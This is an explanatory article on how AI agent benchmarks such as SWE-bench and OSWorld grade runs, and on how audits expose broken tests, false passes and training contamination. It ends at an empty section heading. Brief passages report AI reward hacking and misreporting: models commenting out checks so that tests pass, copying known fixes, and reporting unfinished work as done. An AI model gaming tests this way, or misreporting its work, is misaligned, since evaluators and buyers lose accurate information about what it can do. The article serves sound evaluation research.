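# Agent benchmark scores, task competence and the security of evaluation pipelines

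## How an agent benchmark turns a run into a score

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure what AI agents can do. An agent here is an AI model that works over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a web browser. It runs a command, reads the output and uses it to choose the next command. The tasks are small pieces of real computer work, like fixing a bug or placing an order in an online shop. An automatic check tests whether the agent succeeded at each task. The agent's score is the share of tasks it succeeded at, and it appears on a public ranking called a leaderboard.

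In earlier tests of language models, the model gave one answer and a program compared it with a key. Agent evaluations test whether a model can use tools in a feedback loop to solve complex problems, as Hamin and Edelman explain in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models at the US standards agency NIST. Producing a score this way takes much more machinery, which together makes up the evaluation pipeline: the task text, the environment in which the agent works, the agent's run, the grader and the reporting. The grader (also called a verifier, evaluator or oracle) is the code, set of tests or judging model that decides whether the agent passed. The transcript (also called a trace or trajectory) records the agent's reasoning, its actions and the information it received during the run.

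### One bug report, followed to the leaderboard

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs there in "issues", and developers answer with "pull requests", which are proposed changes that often include new tests. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The human fix serves as the reference solution, or "gold patch".

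OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints one of these tasks, from the algebra library SymPy. SymPy's `kernS` function turns text into a formula. A user reports that the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` makes it crash because the code refers to the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The agent receives this short report and a copy of SymPy from before the fix, but not the tests or the reference solution.

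The agent might then search the code for `kernS`, open the file, reproduce the crash, find the code path where `kern` never gets a value, edit a few lines and try the example again. It finishes by submitting a patch, which is a text file listing the lines to add and remove.

The pipeline resets SymPy to its state before the fix, applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. In this task, the new line checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix, and they check that the patch has not broken something else. The task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test in both groups passes. There is no partial credit, and the transcript does not affect the result.

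The score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Most published scores refer to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after 93 software developers screened a large sample of the original tasks. The SymPy pass adds 0.2 percentage points to a score on that set.

A leaderboard row usually names only a model, but the score reflects both the model and its scaffold, the software that supplies tools and feeds results back. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Brand and Denain's tooling, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different setup. Because the official SWE-bench leaderboard mixes simple agent loops with systems that make several attempts at a task, it also has a separate track on which every model runs inside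 the same minimal agent. The set of tasks can vary too. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it could validate on its own machines, and its page for the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

### How three other benchmarks grade

Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to complete at a command line, and an automatic check of the result determines whether each attempt passes. Version 4.1 has 66 tasks. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* reports the mean score over three attempts per task, and an attempt that would have passed scores zero if the agent broke the integrity rules.

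Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced **WebArena**, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. If the task is a question, the grader compares the agent's reply with a stored answer by requiring an exact match, checking that the reply contains the answer, or having a language model judge whether the two mean the same. If the task is an action, a program inspects the site's database or pages for the expected change.

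**OSWorld** gives an agent 369 tasks on a full desktop computer, which runs in a virtual machine and which the agent controls by mouse and keyboard. After each run, the pipeline copies files and settings out of the machine, and a script written for that task checks them (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, *OSWorld*, 2024). A partly completed task can earn a fraction of a point, and the agent earns credit on an infeasible task by declaring it infeasible.

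XLANG's *OSWorld* page announced a repaired version of the benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025 and OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Developers get onto the verified leaderboard by having the maintainers run their agent, though trusted institutions may submit transcripts and monitoring data instead.

All four benchmarks grade things the agent has produced or touched: a patch, a reply, a database entry, or a file on a machine it controlled for the whole run. This is also why people can attack the graders. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's agent scored 100% on six of the eight without solving a task.

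### Two inferences from a pass

People who quote a score tend to conclude both that the agent did the tasks and that an agent which does such tasks is competent at the work they represent. In the SymPy case, better tests could help establish whether the patch repaired `kernS`, but they could not establish whether an agent that repairs bugs of this kind can do a software engineer's job.

Brand and Denain examined the external validity of SWE-bench Verified, that is, whether its results carry over to settings outside the test. Around 90% of its tasks are fixes that an experienced engineer could finish within an hour, 87% are bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. The selection favours clearly written issues with one well-defined solution, unlike most engineering work. So a perfect score with perfect grading would show that an agent can fix small, well-described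 bugs in famous Python projects. That is a much narrower claim than readers are likely to take from a headline percentage, though Brand and Denain thought it worth knowing and called the benchmark one of the best public tests of coding agents.

The other conclusion, that a pass means a finished task, can be wrong in two ways. A run can pass even though the agent did not do the task (a **false pass**), or fail even though it did (a **false fail**).

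OpenAI describes a task that is likely to produce a false fail. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that one function ignores its `copy` argument. A natural repair is to make the argument work. But the hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent cannot see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to pass.

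False passes attract less notice because nobody complains about a passing result. Tests check particular inputs, so a wrong patch gets through if no test uses an input on which it fails. Jimenez and colleagues describe how their model SWE-Llama patched the documentation tool Sphinx with code that behaved as if a certain setting were always on. The patch failed because one test ran with the setting off. Without that test, the faulty patch could have counted as a success. Brand and Denain point to research that found patches that pass the benchmark's tests but introduce new bugs, some of which show up only when one runs the project's whole test suite.

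The SymPy task is open to the same doubt. Its new test uses the same input as the bug report, so a patch with a special rule for that input alone would pass. The developers who screened the task still gave its tests the best possible mark, because their instructions asked them to judge whether the tests reject valid solutions. They could mention tests that are easy to game only in a free-text field for other problems. The 2024 screening therefore searched systematically for false fails and much more loosely for false passes. Flaws of both kinds exist outside SWE-bench too. The slides for *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* list faulty text matching in WebArena and outdated reference solutions in OSWorld.

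### What the errors do to the total

Let c be the true success rate, the share of tasks the agent really does. Let n be the false-fail rate, the share of those finished tasks that the grader rejects, and p the false-pass rate, the share of unfinished tasks that it accepts. Then

observed score = c(1 − n) + (1 − c)p

The first term is the share of tasks the agent completes and the grader passes, and the second is the share it fails but the grader passes anyway. If c = 60%, n = 10% and p = 15%, the first term is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% and the second is 0.4 × 0.15 = 6%, so the observed score is 60%, exactly equal to c. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, though, the grader would mark 30 finished tasks as failures and 30 unfinished ones as successes, so 60 verdicts would be wrong and one in ten reported passes would be false.

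The cancellation is an accident of the numbers. It happens only when cn equals (1 − c)p, and with the same grader it disappears as soon as the agent gets better or worse:

| True success rate | Real passes | False passes | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 18% | 12% | 30% |
| 60% | 54% | 6% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 1.5% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

This grader scores weak agents too high and strong agents too low. It also narrows the gap between them, because each point of true improvement adds only 1 − n − p, or 0.75 points, to the score.

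Solving the formula for c, the true rate, requires estimates of n and p as well as the published score. If the score is 60% and n is 10%, the true rate is about 67% when p is zero and 50% when p is 30%. A leaderboard score of 60% published without error rates is compatible with either.

The values of n and p also depend on the agent, not only on the grader. An agent that gives up when it is stuck produces few false passes, while one that keeps trying until the tests pass, by whatever means, may produce many. A second agent with a true success rate of 50%, the same n and a p of 40% would score 45% + 20% = 65% and outrank the first agent, even though the first is better.

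### Passing without the ability

**Reward hacking** means raising a score without doing the intended task. NIST's *Background* links it to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for success. If a loophole also earns the reward, training can reinforce its use. In their own centre's transcripts, Hamin and Edelman found models commenting out checks so that unit tests would pass. On security tasks, models crashed a server with a crude denial-of-service attack instead of exploiting the specific vulnerability they were supposed to target. NIST argues that the evaluator's intent is what counts for the measurement, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking the spirit of the task.

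**Training contamination** means that benchmark tasks or their answers were in the model's training data. It happens before the run, and the transcript may look like ordinary competent work. Brand and Denain rate the risk as high for SWE-bench Verified because the projects are public and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. **Solution lookup**, which NIST calls solution contamination, means that the agent finds the answer during the run, for example by opening a newer version of the project on GitHub that already contains the fix. Unlike training contamination, it leaves steps in the transcript that an auditor can find.

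Usage is not settled, and some researchers count lookup as reward hacking. Keeping the terms separate is useful because a pass obtained by lookup can be true. A model that comments out the checks leaves the bug in place, so its pass is false. But when a model remembers or copies the human fix, its patch removes the bug, so the pass is true by the definition above and the formula counts it under c. The score is still flawed, but false-pass rates will not reveal the problem.

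In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that a benchmark has **protocol validity** if earning the score requires the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Without protocol validity, the score does not support a claim about that ability. The protocol consists of the environment, the information the agent can reach, the scoring rule, and any evidence that the agent earned its credit in the intended way. In one of their cases, from the AutoLab benchmark, the task is to discover a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts items in order. The best design is public, and the agent wrote it out and received full marks. Its transcript shows no search of its own, so although the answer is correct, the score does not show whether the agent can discover such a network.

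The failure can occur even when the agent isn't trying to cheat, or does nothing at all. In WildClawBench, another benchmark in the same study, an empty submission received full credit.

If "necessary" is read strictly, most coding tasks would fail the condition whenever the agent has internet access, even if it looks nothing up, because fixes for public bugs are nearly always somewhere online. Shao and colleagues make the condition workable by calling a score misleading only if three things are true: the protocol exposed a shortcut, the shortcut affected the result, and the grader gave credit for it. An agent that opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it has not inflated its score. Where a comparison is possible, they measure inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

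### Who relies on the scores

Companies choose coding tools partly by these numbers. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Investors read the scores too. Rolfes (2026) rated the durability of Anthropic's competitive position at 9.0 out of 10 in *Anthropic*, a June 2026 note for the financial data firm PitchBook. Rolfes's first piece of evidence was Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, 69.2% to 58.6%, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, though Rolfes added that the company's hold on its customers mattered more than the benchmark. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro a month later, after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

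AI laboratories also use such scores in safety decisions, where false fails may be the more serious error because they hide abilities the laboratory is trying to detect. A buyer loses most from false passes, which make a tool look better than it is. In 2024 OpenAI was using SWE-bench as one of several measures of whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level for acting autonomously. It built SWE-bench Verified because it had concluded that the original benchmark understated its models' abilities.

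## Checking that coding tasks and tests are sound

An auditor who wants to estimate a coding benchmark's false-pass and false-fail rates has to read its tasks one by one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a list of what to look for, the **Agentic Benchmark Checklist**. The list draws on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and the researchers' experience building benchmarks. It rests on two conditions. **Task validity** means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. An impossible task breaks this condition, and so does one with the answer left in the environment. **Outcome validity** means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent solved the task. A test suite that passes a wrong patch breaks this condition.

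To check task validity, the auditor asks whether the instructions specify the tool versions the agent needs, and whether the pipeline halts when an outside service goes down, clears leftovers from the previous task, and keeps the answers out of the agent's reach. The builders should also have frozen the environment at release and written a program that solves the task automatically, to prove that it can be solved. If agents keep failing an easy-looking task in trial runs, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard tasks, there may be a shortcut.

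The outcome checks for coding graders are that a person has verified the tests, that a tool has measured their coverage (how much of the code they run), and that no test is "flaky" (passing on one run and failing on the next with the same code). Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the machines running an evaluation can by itself shift a coding score by more than the few points that often separate the top models.

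When Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

### Control runs

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent should look up the rules and refuse. Zhu and colleagues submitted an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%. The empty responses passed because doing nothing leaves the booking as it should be when the request is impossible.

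An agent that completes nothing scores exactly p, the false-pass rate, so the do-nothing run measures p directly, at least for agents that give up. The run also makes the 35% hard to interpret, because a reader cannot tell how many of those passes came from requests that doing nothing would have satisfied.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a fuller set of controls for a benchmark of 100 coding tasks that practising engineers wrote. Before release, the reference solution to each task had to score 1.0, and both the untouched code and a change with no effect had to score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with control patches that the grader must classify correctly. These include alternative correct patches, which expose tests that are too strict, and lazy or adversarial patches, which expose tests that are too weak.

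SWE-bench passes the simple controls because its builders ran the tests before and after each human fix. Its faults appear when a patch differs from the human fix, as agents' patches routinely do.

### Tests that reject correct patches

The best-known search for these faults is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

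In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of the human fix that the task description doesn't mention. One task is to make a diagram tool in the code checker Pylint read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working patch that uses any other function name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked behaviour that the description doesn't ask for. One such task comes from a SymPy pull request that fixed three separate issues with the function `nthroot_mod`. The tests check all three fixes, although the description covers only one of the issues. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

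An auditor could catch both examples without running an agent, by checking whether the description includes the names the tests import and whether the pull request closes issues other than the one the agent receives. Both tasks still passed the 2024 screening, in which three experts reviewed each candidate.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks the engineers reviewed. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of all 500. That figure is a minimum, because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests probably don't reject most correct patches. They may well accept wrong ones, but a sample chosen from a model's failures is poorly suited to finding that problem.

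If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the faulty tasks could largely explain the slowdown in progress. But some models were passing tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them.

### Evidence of training contamination

One of OpenAI's examples is a Django task whose tests depend on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

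OpenAI then tested the benchmark for contamination. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, tests and reference solution, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns each to find out what they had memorized. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each one revealed, and a second judge checked the strong cases of contamination to confirm that GPT-5 had not given away too much.

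All three models could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the fix for a Django login function after seeing a fragment of the description, but that fix is two lines long and the fragment partly implies it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a developer's comment word for word, along with the lines of code beneath it, from a change to the astronomy library Astropy. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task identifier and returned the new text pattern for checking usernames, with line numbers. The last two examples are stronger evidence that the models had seen the solutions before, because nobody could work out a comment's wording or a line number from a bug report.

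These probes show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores, because a model that remembers a fix may also be able to write it unaided. OpenAI did report evidence that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, because they knew details needed to pass the underspecified tests. Contamination therefore gives a model a larger advantage when tests are so narrow that they accept only the original author's wording. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

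### The replacement

Human reviewers had also screened SWE-bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) report in *SWE-Bench Pro* that a professional engineer reviewed every problem, clarified the description, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that the problem was solvable.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks in which Claude analysed the tests. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. For example, one task asks that users of a forum program be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address, so neither checks this requirement. Another task has tests that only a wrong answer can pass. It comes from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, whose developers first wrote the "is not one of" operator so that it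 behaved like "is one of". The benchmark took its tests from that version, so a correct operator fails. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion five months after its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents, which could run the tests and inspect the project's code, then examined each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged it from the description, tests and reference solution before they could use the pipeline's analysis. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks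 (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The reviewers sorted the faults into four main kinds:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They enforce details of the human fix that the prompt leaves open | Lowers it |
| Underspecified prompt | It omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce | Lowers it |
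| Misleading prompt | It points the agent to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Lowers it |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the requested feature | Raises it |

The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Those records don't reveal lenient tests, which let incorrect solutions pass. Lenient tests were the most common problem in the random sample on LessWrong, which had no such filter.

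### Points earned on broken tasks

On those 731 tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points, so at least 10.3 of the 80.3 points came from broken ones. That minimum is 7.7 points using the agents' count of 200 broken tasks and 14.4 using the engineers' count of 249.

The minimum holds only if the model passed every sound task, which is unlikely. If it instead passed every broken task, 50.3 points of its score came from sound tasks, which means it passed 72% of them. Its success rate on sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 100%. Outsiders would need to know which tasks are broken to narrow that range, and Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish labels for individual tasks.

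A pass on a broken task may still be valid, and it doesn't prove that the agent cheated. When test coverage is low, a patch that passes may be complete or incomplete. When a test is too strict, the agent may have guessed the developers' choice from the conventions of the surrounding code, remembered it from training, or found it during the run. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

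Weak tests cannot explain all of these points, though. By the engineers' labels, at least 14.4 points came from broken tasks, and at most 9.4 of those came from tasks whose main fault was low test coverage. At least 5 points therefore came from tasks with other main faults, most of which should have made the tasks harder to pass. By the agents' labels, that figure is at least 3.6 points. Some of these passes may be good guesses at what an ambiguous task required, but they should be the first ones checked for signs of memorization or copying.

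### Stronger test suites

To find false passes, an auditor has to write new tests and run them on patches that have already passed. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks, at about $1.60 per task, and ran them on both the human fix and the agents' patches. Two of the researchers examined by hand every case where an agent's patch behaved differently from the human fix. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, requires curve fitting to handle missing data. The original test removes values from x and y together, but one agent's patch crashed on a new test with data missing only from x.

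In SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 tasks had weak tests. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed those tasks, 92 were wrong. The program that reads test results from the log also had a fault, which an auditor who read only the tests would miss. It misread entries that ran over two lines and recorded stray messages as test names. Correcting the fault changed the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

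*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same first author as UTBoost, looks for weaknesses in the tests more aggressively and reports that UTBoost strengthened only 10 tasks. SWE-ABS first identifies the lines of code connected to the human fix and has a language model write tests for any of those lines that no existing test runs. A model then writes "mutants", altered versions of the human fix that are meant to contain a subtle error but still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant behaves differently from the fix. SWE-ABS adds a test to catch any mutant that behaves differently but still passes, and loosens any test that rejects a correct alternative.

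This process strengthened the tests for half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 leaderboard agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

It is debatable whether all of those patches deserved to fail. In one task, an agent must change how Django passes a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses only a text password, and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. SWE-ABS added a test with a non-text password, and all 25 failed. The error is real, because the receiving function accepts only text, but a reader of the issue could reasonably think that nobody had asked for support for numeric passwords. Type errors like this one made up 13% of a sample of 100 rejected patches,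 according to the slides for *SWE-ABS* (2026), while 46% had wrong logic and 29% were incomplete fixes.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid unfair rejections by tying each new test to the task description. A GPT-5.5 agent breaks the description into separate requirements, looks for ones the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. A test counts only if the human fix passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then judges, without relying on the human fix, whether the description requires the tested behaviour. One patch that failed this audit was supposed to make compressed files smaller. It cut off the end of the data, leaving a file that no program could open, and had passed originally because the test checked only the length.

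Across five benchmarks, the audit refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs, or 34.4%. The last column below applies the formula for the observed score to these counts to give the refuted runs as a share of all runs that did not finish the task, assuming the graders produced no false fails.

| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Share of passes refuted | Implied false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
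| SWE-bench Verified | 80.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 64.7% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.4% | 36.4% | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 45.7% | 25.8% | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 35.4% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 23% |

DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon use tests written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of borrowed ones. These two benchmarks had the highest shares of refuted passes, so Yao and colleagues concluded that careful test design does not remove the problem. The last column supports that conclusion but suggests that the new tests are no worse than the old ones. In all five benchmarks, the grader accepted about a quarter of the unfinished work. Agents leave more work unfinished on a harder benchmark, so more of the passes there are false. The estimate is rough because SWE-Marathon contributes only 79 runs and because false fails, which are surely common on SWE-bench Pro,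 would make the true rate higher than estimated.

TestJack refuted 7.6% of passes on SWE-bench Verified, whereas SWE-ABS had rejected nearly 20%. Some of the gap may reflect better patches from a newer model, since the two projects tested different agents, and some probably reflects a different standard. When Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three of their benchmarks, their own full audit agreed with only about half of its rejections. But the full audit agreed just as rarely with a cheaper variant of TestJack, which reuses the tests from a few audited runs on every other run of the same task. The full audit is also a model's judgment. The number of false passes depends heavily on how much one thinks unwritten requirements should count, so anyone who reports that number should also publish the tests behind it.

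### Automated task checkers

Other tools examine the task instead of the patches. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a language model the instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings together and prompts it to find contradictions among them. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found instructions that named one heart-recording file while the reference solution read another. A second task required chemical formulas in a standard notation, but its grader searched the answer for the drug's ordinary name. Nine subject experts had helped review the benchmark, but its creators confirmed all 12 defects the team reported.

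BenchGuard's accuracy is better tested against faults that someone else found. Experts had independently corrected 24 faults in 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, and BenchGuard, using five models together, matched 20 of them exactly for under $15. It is harder to measure what share of BenchGuard's alarms are real, because an alarm that isn't on the experts' list may be a mistake or a fault that the experts missed.

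Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran a similar checker, ABA, on 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks, and in 14.1% of the coding tasks. The team compared ABA's findings with repairs the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently. ABA had found 14 of the 21 faults they repaired, or 17 counting partial matches. Of its 24 findings, 14 matched a repair exactly. It also flagged the Pylint and SymPy tasks that OpenAI had singled out. At this level of accuracy, a checker is useful for listing tasks for people to review, as OpenAI did with its filter, but maintainers would be unwise to delete tasks based on its findings alone.

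When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, whereas stronger tests had lowered scores. ABA reserves its "major" rating for faults that make a task unsolvable, so removing those tasks mostly removes failures, and the false passes on the remaining tasks still count towards the score. Removing any tasks that agents tend to fail will raise the average, whether or not the tasks are broken. An auditor who only removes faulty tasks or only strengthens tests will therefore shift the score in a predictable direction.

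### What laboratories disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to acknowledge some of these problems in their launch announcements, though both still published the scores. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 marked its SWE-bench Pro score with a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorization screens had flagged some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version.

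AI developers also report results on private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for the previous model, but did not disclose the tasks or how they were vetted. Private tasks are much less likely to leak into training data, which is one reason OpenAI favours them, but outsiders cannot run any of the checks above on them. As a compromise, Pigott released 24 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, with their environments, graders and results, and kept the other 76 private.

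## Checking what computer-use benchmarks measure

Desktop and web tasks are harder to grade than coding tasks. A coding benchmark can freeze a copy of a project, and its grader can run the code that the agent wrote. Some desktop and web tasks depend on live websites, which change without warning. Most also allow several valid sequences of actions, since a user can often change a setting through a menu, a keyboard shortcut or a command. The grader therefore usually checks only the files, settings or web page that the agent left behind.

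The research group Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld task by task and found that some such checks pass wrong results and others fail correct ones. In one task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the agent is told to zoom out a little. The grader checks only that the zoom level has fallen, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% still passes. In another, the agent is told to find hire cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The grader requires a time of noon on both days, although the instruction doesn't specify a time.

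One of the two reviewers classified all 361 tasks (OSWorld's 369 minus eight that need Google Drive), and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. OSWorld scores are commonly used as evidence that an agent can operate a graphical interface and as a measure of progress over time. The reviewers' percentages are approximate, but they are directly relevant to both uses.

### Interface skill and scripting

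About 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal. In one, the user asks the agent to force-quit a frozen word processor from the command line. Another 30% are meant to be done through the graphical interface, but a script can do much of the work. One of these tasks is to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. Once the agent finds out which spreadsheet is open, a few lines of Python can do the rest.

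OSWorld's grader accepts scripted solutions, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure whether agents get things done on a computer, but it weakens any claim about clicking and typing. Terminal and scriptable tasks make up 45 of every 100 tasks. If an agent scores 70% and every verdict is right, its success rate on the other 55 could be anywhere from 45% to 100%. The rate is 45% if the agent passed all of the terminal and scriptable tasks, because it then passed only 25 of the other 55. It is 100% if the agent passed all 55 and failed only terminal or scriptable tasks.

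The range shrinks as scores rise. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without a separate channel for running code. By the same arithmetic, the model must have passed at least 75% of the tasks that resist scripting. But an agent without that channel can still script by opening a terminal on the desktop. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets although its scaffold included no code tool.

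A better test of interface skill prevents agents from using scripts. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, in which agents see only screenshots and act only by clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. With code tools instead of the browser, the top models scored two or three points higher and cost a third to a half as much to run. For office work of this kind, the best models no longer need scripts to succeed, and scripting mainly saves money. Most of the lost points came from misreading the screen, and the agents usually still reported the work as done.

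### Scores from different years

According to Epoch AI, about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors. One task's stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers could not identify. These errors matter most when comparing the highest-scoring agents, the best of which scored 90.2% in August 2026. A gap of two or three points between top agents may depend on how they happen to perform on faulty tasks.

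In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It earned full credit on 42 tasks in every run and on two more in four of the five runs. It never earned full credit on the other six. These consistent failures could come from gaps in the model's ability or faults in the tasks, so an auditor should read those six tasks first.

About 10% of tasks also rely on live web data. One is to find the cheapest hotel in New York next weekend, and its grader looks for elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's page, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible. In a stricter test by Aggarwal and colleagues, three people independently judged whether each of the 369 tasks required a live public service, and the team kept only the 295 that all three agreed did not. An agent's score on the other 74 could change over time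 even if the agent and the benchmark stayed the same.

Benchmark repairs usually raise scores, since fixing an impossible task lets an agent score higher without having improved. The OSWorld-Verified release of July 2025 changed most of the instructions and grading functions, and the maintainers have since changed about another 10% of the instructions. Xie and colleagues therefore ask developers who run the latest version to compare their results with the new results. Epoch AI still attributes much of the rise in scores from under 10% to almost 70% to better computer use, but measuring the improvement exactly would require rerunning the old agents on the current tasks.

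The software that carries an agent's actions to the desktop can also make a run fail. Aggarwal and colleagues built a program that records which keys and clicks a desktop receives. With one common set of tools, 11 of 94 supported actions went wrong. For example, a request to type "<" produced ">", and accented letters disappeared. One model's scaffold scrolled up when instructed to scroll down. When such a fault leaves a task unfinished, the grader correctly fails the run, so checking the grader would not reveal the problem. The agent loses credit because of an error it did not make.

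### An audit of 150 recorded failures

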